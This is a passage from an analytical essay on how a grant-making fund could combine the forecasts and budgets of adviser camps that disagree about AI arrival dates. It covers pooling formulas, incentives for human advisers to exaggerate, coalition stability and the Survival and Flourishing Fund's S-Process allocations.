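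The linear pool is also safer for a fund that adjusts its weights based on a track record. A camp that is nearly certain and wrong can ruin a logarithmic pool's forecast but not a linear pool's. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) show that one such mistake can leave a logarithmic pool with a loss that later forecasts never make up. They also prove that a fund can learn nearly the best weights for a logarithmic pool over a long series of forecasts if every expert is calibrated, meaning that events an expert calls 10% likely happen 10% of the time. Our fund will have only a handful of forecasts and no proof that its camps are calibrated, so it can't rely on that result.

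### When the forecast decides the budget

In most of these tests the forecasters had no reason to want a particular pooled answer, but advisers to a fund do. Chambers and colleagues showed that camp A gains by reporting 100% and camp B by reporting 0%, which turns the linear pool into a 50/50 split.

Exaggeration does little harm in the running example, since honest reports would have given 45%. It does more harm when the weights differ. Suppose camp A has earned 92% of the weight and honest reports would give a pool of 75%. If camp B reports 0%, camp A can report 87% and get exactly the $80 million of fast work it wants, so camp B's opinion no longer has any effect. The logarithmic pool is undefined if one camp reports 100% and the other 0%, so the funder would have to cap the reports.

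A median is much harder to manipulate, because an adviser whose number is already at or above it can't raise it by saying 100%. Medians also did well in the 2022 tournament, and *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median of 30 forecasts generally beat the mean in tournament data. With only two camps, the funder could add a number of its own, such as 45%, and take the median of the three. Neither camp could then gain by exaggerating. But the result would be 45% whenever one camp was above that number and the other below, so the camps' honest answers would almost never affect it.

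Scoring rules pay advisers for accuracy. Suppose the fund promises each camp $1 million in 2032, minus $1 million times the square of its error. An honest report maximizes a camp's expected payment, but if camp A says 81% instead of 80%, it expects to lose only $100 and moves $500,000 into fast work. If it says 100%, it expects to lose $40,000 and moves $10 million. A larger prize would reduce the exaggeration but not eliminate it, because a slight exaggeration costs almost nothing. Camp A also thinks there is an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive before the payment does, which may make the money useless to it.

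The funder could also make each camp stake money on its forecast. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) weights each forecast in the pool by the forecaster's wager. If camp A staked $3 million and camp B $1 million, the linear pool would be 62.5%. A camp then has to risk money to gain influence, but a richer or less cautious camp will count for more even if it knows no more.

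Anonymous elicitation helps with a different kind of dishonesty. An adviser who has argued publicly for short timelines may privately have moved to 50% and not want colleagues to know, and anonymity makes this easier to admit. It doesn't stop advisers from misreporting their views to influence where the money goes. If even the funder doesn't know who gave which estimate, it also can't track anyone's record or see who copied whom. An outside person could keep the names and give the funder only the estimates and scores.

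Separating the forecast from the budget as far as possible seems more promising. The funder can use timelines that its advisers published before the fund existed, when they had nothing to gain from it, and ask them to explain any large change. It can also consult good forecasters who have no project to fund. For near-term questions, it can use AI forecasters, which are cheap and don't depend on its grants.

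Even honest advisers may answer a different question from the one the funder has in mind. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how a report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel presented a figure as the probability that AI progress would be rapid, when the survey had asked what share of the panelists would choose the word "rapid" in 2030. Someone certain that 60% of them would choose it should answer 60%, even though that person is certain that a majority will call progress rapid. A funder that took this answer as a 60% probability of rapid progress would misallocate a lot of money.

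### What separate budgets do for accuracy

Giving each camp $50 million does not combine their evidence. Neither camp has to learn from the other, and the budgets stay the same when one camp's predictions fail. After the two events above, a pooling fund with honest advisers would spend $75 million on fast work, but with fixed budgets it would still spend $50 million. By the fund's own updated probabilities, that shortfall is as bad as losing $12 million.

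Separate, fixed budgets can keep a rival research program alive when the pooled forecast changes. With constant returns, a small change in that forecast can switch all the money from one kind of work to the other. Good teams then lose their funding, and a team that took five years to build can't be ready again in six months. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2032, a fund that dropped slow work in 2027 would have to start that work over.

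Rival camps are also useful for later forecasts. Peng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a weaker forecaster can add more to a pool than a stronger one if its errors are different. A fund that lets camp B disappear keeps only advisers who are likely to be wrong together, as both groups were about AI in 2022. But Wilson's result with the 274 AI forecasters is a reason not to keep everyone. A camp deserves support for its different view only if it also forecasts reasonably well.

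The fund can keep that second opinion for less than half its budget. Suppose it still has $50 million to spend and regards the camps as equally likely to be right. If it can watch two events like those above before it spends, and they bear on the arrival date, the information is worth about $5 million. That would pay for several researchers in each camp to make forecasts, defend them and build models that the other camp can criticize. The fund could then pool the results and spend the remaining $45 million accordingly.

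## Which method keeps a coalition together

A fund can learn from its second camp only while that camp stays. Advisers can resign, and donors who share a fund can send their next gift elsewhere. An arrangement is stable if no camp expects to do better by leaving, given its own probabilities and values.

### When a camp would leave

Suppose each camp's donors supplied half of our fund's $100 million and can take their half back. With logarithmic returns and f = s, a camp that gives early arrival a probability of p scores a budget with x million for fast work at

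p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(100 − x)

If the camps split up, camp A spends its $50 million on fast work and camp B spends its $50 million on slow work.

| | Fast work | Camp A's score | Camp B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, with the linear pool | $45 million | 3.85 | 3.99 |
| Apart, with half the money each | $50 million | 3.91 | 3.91 |

A 1% larger budget adds about 0.01 to either score. Leaving is therefore as good for camp A as adding about $7 million to the joint fund, so camp A would leave. Camp B would stay, because the break-up is as bad for it as losing about $7 million.

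If leaving costs nothing, $50 million of fast work is the only stable amount. With any less, camp A would do better by leaving, and with any more, camp B would. But leaving usually costs money, since a new foundation needs a board, lawyers and staff.

| Share of its money each camp would lose by separating | Fast work that both camps would accept |
|---|---|
| None | $50 million only |
| 5% | $46–53 million |
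| 10% | $42–56 million |

The linear pool's $45 million allocation is stable if splitting up would cost each camp at least about 6% of its money, or $3.2 million. The logarithmic pool's $40 million allocation is stable only if splitting up would cost each camp at least 13% of its money.

The stable amount of fast work depends on who owns the money. If camp A's donors had supplied $30 million and camp B's $70 million, and either camp could withdraw its share without penalty, the only stable budget would spend $30 million on fast work. A better forecasting record for camp A would not change this figure.

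Keeping the coalition together can therefore conflict with learning from evidence. In the last section, two correct predictions by camp A raised the linear pool to 75%. If camp B still puts the probability at 10%, it will judge staying to be 44% worse than leaving, measured in budget, and will withdraw its money just when the fund has learned the most. Fixed budgets avoid this only because they don't respond to the evidence.

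How well pooling holds a coalition together depends a great deal on whether the camps have good joint projects. With constant returns, pooling can be far less stable or far more stable. At 45%, the linear pool puts the whole $100 million into slow work, which Camp A values at 20, while leaving would give it 50. But if the whistleblower defense fund is available, the pool funds it instead, and each camp values the result at 70. Both camps then have a strong reason to stay, whereas separate budgets without deals give them nothing they couldn't get by parting.

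### Advisers who own none of the money

Most foundation staff can't take half the budget with them if they leave. If camp A's advisers resign, the funder keeps the whole $100 million and may listen only to camp B, which would cut fast work to $10 million. Camp A's score would then fall from 3.85 to 2.74, as bad as losing two-thirds of the budget. Resigning would look better only if its advisers could raise about $30 million elsewhere for fast work. By this measure, they should accept almost any pooling formula.

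People also resign for reasons the score leaves out. An adviser who loses every argument for three years may decide that another employer would make better use of their time, even if the grants get slightly worse without them. An adviser who stays can exaggerate, as the last section described, or stop trying.

A single donor can deal with this without giving up much. If the camps deserve equal weight, moving $5 million from slow work to fast work makes the fund's grants only slightly less effective, and letting camp A choose how to spend that money might keep several good advisers. But the donor can withdraw the offer at any time, so it gives the camp much less security than a budget the camp could take with it if it left.

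### Eight weeks of discussion

The problem would disappear if the camps could talk until they agreed. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much discussion narrows strong disagreements about AI. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarize the results in a post about their report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

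They recruited 22 people. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

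The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The last two rows of the table show the two medians pooled with equal weights.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Linear pool | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. Many participants didn't attribute their change of mind to the arguments. After eight weeks, the pooled number still varied sixfold depending on the formula used.

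Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of this. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, though a commenter noticed that the skeptics left out the point that opened the concerned group's own summary, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

The groups also gave similar forecasts of AI's capabilities. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. A funder's advisers could easily agree on when capable AI will exist and still differ by centuries on the date its grants depend on.

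Participants also looked for cruxes, events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. For the median pair of opponents, one of the best cruxes would be expected to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The two near-term events in our invented example were far more informative. The two groups' best questions mostly differed, so settling one side's question would often leave the other side's view unchanged. The concerned group wanted to know about progress in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the skeptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies had appeared or AI systems had actually sought power.

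One question that was highly informative to both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This suggests that advisers in a camp may change their views together or not at all, so a funder shouldn't count on persuading them one at a time.

The study is a limited guide for a foundation. It concerned the risk of catastrophe, not arrival dates, and the organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly. Colleagues who start at 30% and 50% might converge much more. But a foundation's advisers might also converge less, because they could lose budget by giving way and the study's participants could not. A funder that wants one number will probably need a formula even after a long and honest discussion. The discussion can still improve the numbers that go into the formula and show the camps which projects they both like.

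### A funder that used both methods

The philanthropist Jaan Tallinn gives through a process that uses both separate budgets and an average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the 2025 round, in which twelve advisers called recommenders evaluated applications. Six served on a Main Track. Three served on a Freedom Track, meant to find ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three on a Fairness Track, meant to find ways to empower people who have little power now.

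Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant that shows how much good the next dollar would do, and revises it after discussions with the others. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each direct the next dollar. Software then simulates the spending in small steps. At each step, the recommender whose curve is currently highest directs the money to the applicant whose curve is highest for that recommender. The curves fall as the money accumulates, so later steps go to other recommenders and applicants. Tallinn can adjust the results at the end.

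The fund also built a Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages all twelve recommenders' curves with equal weight and directs money as if it were another adviser. Each curve reflects a person's values as well as their beliefs, so averaging curves differs from averaging probabilities.

The average directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025. The table compares four recipients: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on extinction risk from AI; SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA; FAR AI, which researches AI safety; and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

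| | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Tarbell Center | $286,000 | $47,000 | $48,000 | $402,000 | $783,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 88 recommendations. The average contributed to only 31 of them, and 30, about a third of the list, were funded entirely by a single track, which is one small group of advisers. MIRI depended almost entirely on the Freedom Track, while FAR AI got 74% of its money from the average.

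The average recommender may still have seen value in MIRI. Once the Freedom Track had given MIRI $1.56 million, another dollar for it may have looked less useful than a dollar for FAR AI. If the average had determined how the whole $34 million was divided, MIRI might have received some of it.

By comparison, the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that FAR AI got $313,000 of its $383,000 in that round from the Main Track and only $37,000 from the average, so the same organization can be one group's favorite in one year and a consensus choice in the next. Averaging can fund a project that many people like but nobody strongly favors. Three organizations, including the think tank Pour Demain, got a combined $194,000 from the average and nothing from any track.

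The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its grant process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about. A dissenter can't veto a grant but can publicly disown it. Two recommenders did so with a grant to the Charter Cities Institute. The full $119,000 came from the Freedom Track. Letting dissenters disown grants is an easy way for a coalition to tolerate disagreement, because objectors don't have to pretend they approve.

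These recommenders disagreed about much more than timelines. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) lists about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity, with the rest going to causes as varied as fertility, longevity and mathematics. The tracks also don't match camps neatly, since recommenders in 2025 often funded applications aimed at other tracks.

The process also doesn't test whether co-owners would stay together, because Tallinn supplies all the money. Nor did the fund guarantee each track's budget. It had estimated $2–4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, but Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million and Fairness recommenders $1.8 million. A camp that had joined expecting at least $2 million might well have felt cheated.

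For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each new round has its own recommenders and an estimated $2–4 million, and considers only applications made or assigned to it. The fund says it added them to reach projects that earlier rounds may not have supported. This moves it toward protected budgets for groups whose values differ from those guiding the main round.

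### Rules for a shared budget

When several donors own the money, they need a rule for projects that more than one of them wants to fund. Lightcone Commons, a platform built by developers who worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's software, lets funders join or leave at any time without committing money in advance. Funders can see the applications and simulate where their money would go before they decide.

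The platform's founders say donors have an incentive to wait, because a donor who lets others pay first for a popular project has more left for projects that only that donor values. So when two funders on the platform want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to what each gives in that round. If camp A's donors gave $30 million and camp B's gave $70 million, a $10 million grant to the whistleblower defense fund would cost camp A's donors $3 million and camp B's $7 million.

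Splitting the bill stops a donor from gaining by paying last, but a donor can still pretend to have no interest in the project. The platform's founders call the rule good enough but not perfect. Its practical advantage is that donors can check their own bills without understanding anyone's probabilities.

A more ambitious rule uses the Nash product for the whole budget. Suppose returns are constant and no project does harm. Let s_i be camp i's share of the money and u_i(x) the value it puts on plan x. The rule chooses the plan that maximizes

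u_1(x)^s_1 × u_2(x)^s_2 × …

with one factor for each camp. This rule protects groups of camps as well as single ones, which matters once there are three or more and two of them could leave together. At the chosen plan, moving a little money toward any other plan y can't raise the product. In terms of the values, this means

s_1 × u_1(y)/u_1(x) + s_2 × u_2(y)/u_2(x) + … ≤ 1

Suppose a group with a combined share S could leave and buy a smaller version of y that every member preferred to x. Then S × u_i(y) would be greater than u_i(x) for each member, so each member's term in the sum would be greater than s_i/S. Those terms alone would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. So no group can leave with its own money and buy something all its members prefer.

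The guarantee is incomplete because it counts only what the leavers buy themselves, while our two camps also benefit from each other's work. The table assumes constant returns and only two options, fast and slow work.

| Rule | Fast work | Value to camp A | Value to camp B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | $0 | 20 | 90 |
| Nash product | $40 million | 44 | 58 |
| Half the budget for each camp | $50 million | 50 | 50 |

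Camp A also does better by leaving under the Nash product, which gives it 44. If it leaves with $50 million, its own fast work is worth 40 to it, and the $50 million camp B then spends on slow work is worth another 10, for a total of 50. The fund can prevent this by measuring each camp's gain from what that camp would have after a break-up instead of from zero, which gives the Nash solution from the section on bargaining. With the defense fund available, both versions of the Nash product select it and neither camp wants to leave.

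Donors who can stop giving are in a similar position to a camp that owns half the fund. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares charitable causes, launched a fund in 2026 that pools many people's donations and divides them using a model of 14 worldviews. Small donors accept the model's split or give elsewhere, but anyone who gives more than $500,000 may submit a preferred allocation. This exception offers more say to the donors whose departure would cost the fund most, whether or not that was the reason for it.

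### One name and the same donors

Camps that work under one name share its reputation. If a fund becomes known for a failed prediction about AI, people may also stop supporting its work on pandemics. Separate charities face less of this risk, since donors are unlikely to hold a scandal at one cancer charity against all the others. The camps often draw on the same staff and volunteers too.

This gives the camps a reason to help each other and to stop each other from doing anything embarrassing. If camp A wants to run advertisements announcing that AI will transform civilization by 2031, camp B could threaten to leave, and camp A might settle for advertisements that give a range of dates. The same threat makes it harder for a camp to default on a loan or a bet, because the other camp could leave and the defaulting camp would no longer benefit from its reputation.

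Even a modest fundraising advantage could keep this coalition together. If the joint fund could attract about $7 million that the two camps couldn't raise separately, camp A would no longer gain by leaving the linear pool.

Reputation can also drive camps apart. If camp B expects the advertisements to run and to look foolish in 2032, it has a reason to leave before then. A shared name can push both camps toward respectable projects. Camp A might drop its best idea because it sounds strange, and the fund would then do less good even though it looked more united.

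### What separate budgets cost

A separate budget gives a camp's members a reason to keep the camp going. Suppose camp A has five members who all say 80%, and one of them moves to 40%. If the fund averages the members' views within each camp, camp A's figure falls to 72% and the linear pool falls from 45% to 41%. With separate budgets, spending doesn't change. The adviser who moved is now closer to camp B's 10% than to camp A's 80%, and may have to choose between keeping quiet and leaving the team that pays them.

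The Survival and Flourishing Fund reduces this danger by changing its recommenders for each round. Some turnover is incomplete, since Mowshowitz served in three rounds, but no group has its own budget to defend the next year. Our fund could rotate some advisers between camps or require each camp to reapply for its budget every few years.

Equal budgets also reward camps for splitting. If camp A divided into two camps with the same timeline and the fund gave each of the three camps a third of the budget, fast work would rise from $50 million to $67 million. Camp A would value this as much as a 16% larger total budget. Pooling has the same weakness if every camp gets equal weight, since the linear pool would rise from 45% to 57%. The fund can remove the incentive by tying shares to the money each camp's donors gave. Tying shares to the number of advisers would encourage camps to recruit, and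 would again give extra weight to people who copy one another.

Separate budgets can also duplicate work when two teams investigate the same applicant, interview the same people and reach the same conclusion. Recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process share one set of applications and discuss them together, but even they are short of time. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, reports that he spent well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application.

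The opposite mistake is for each camp to assume that another will fund something, so that none does. Mowshowitz gave low priority to training new researchers and to organizations that support other organizations, partly because he thought other recommenders would probably fund them. That guess was at least partly right in 2025, when MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, got $289,000, all of it from the Main Track. If every recommender had made the same guess, MATS might have received nothing. Camps with separate budgets should therefore show each other their draft grants before committing the money, so they can see both overlaps and gaps.
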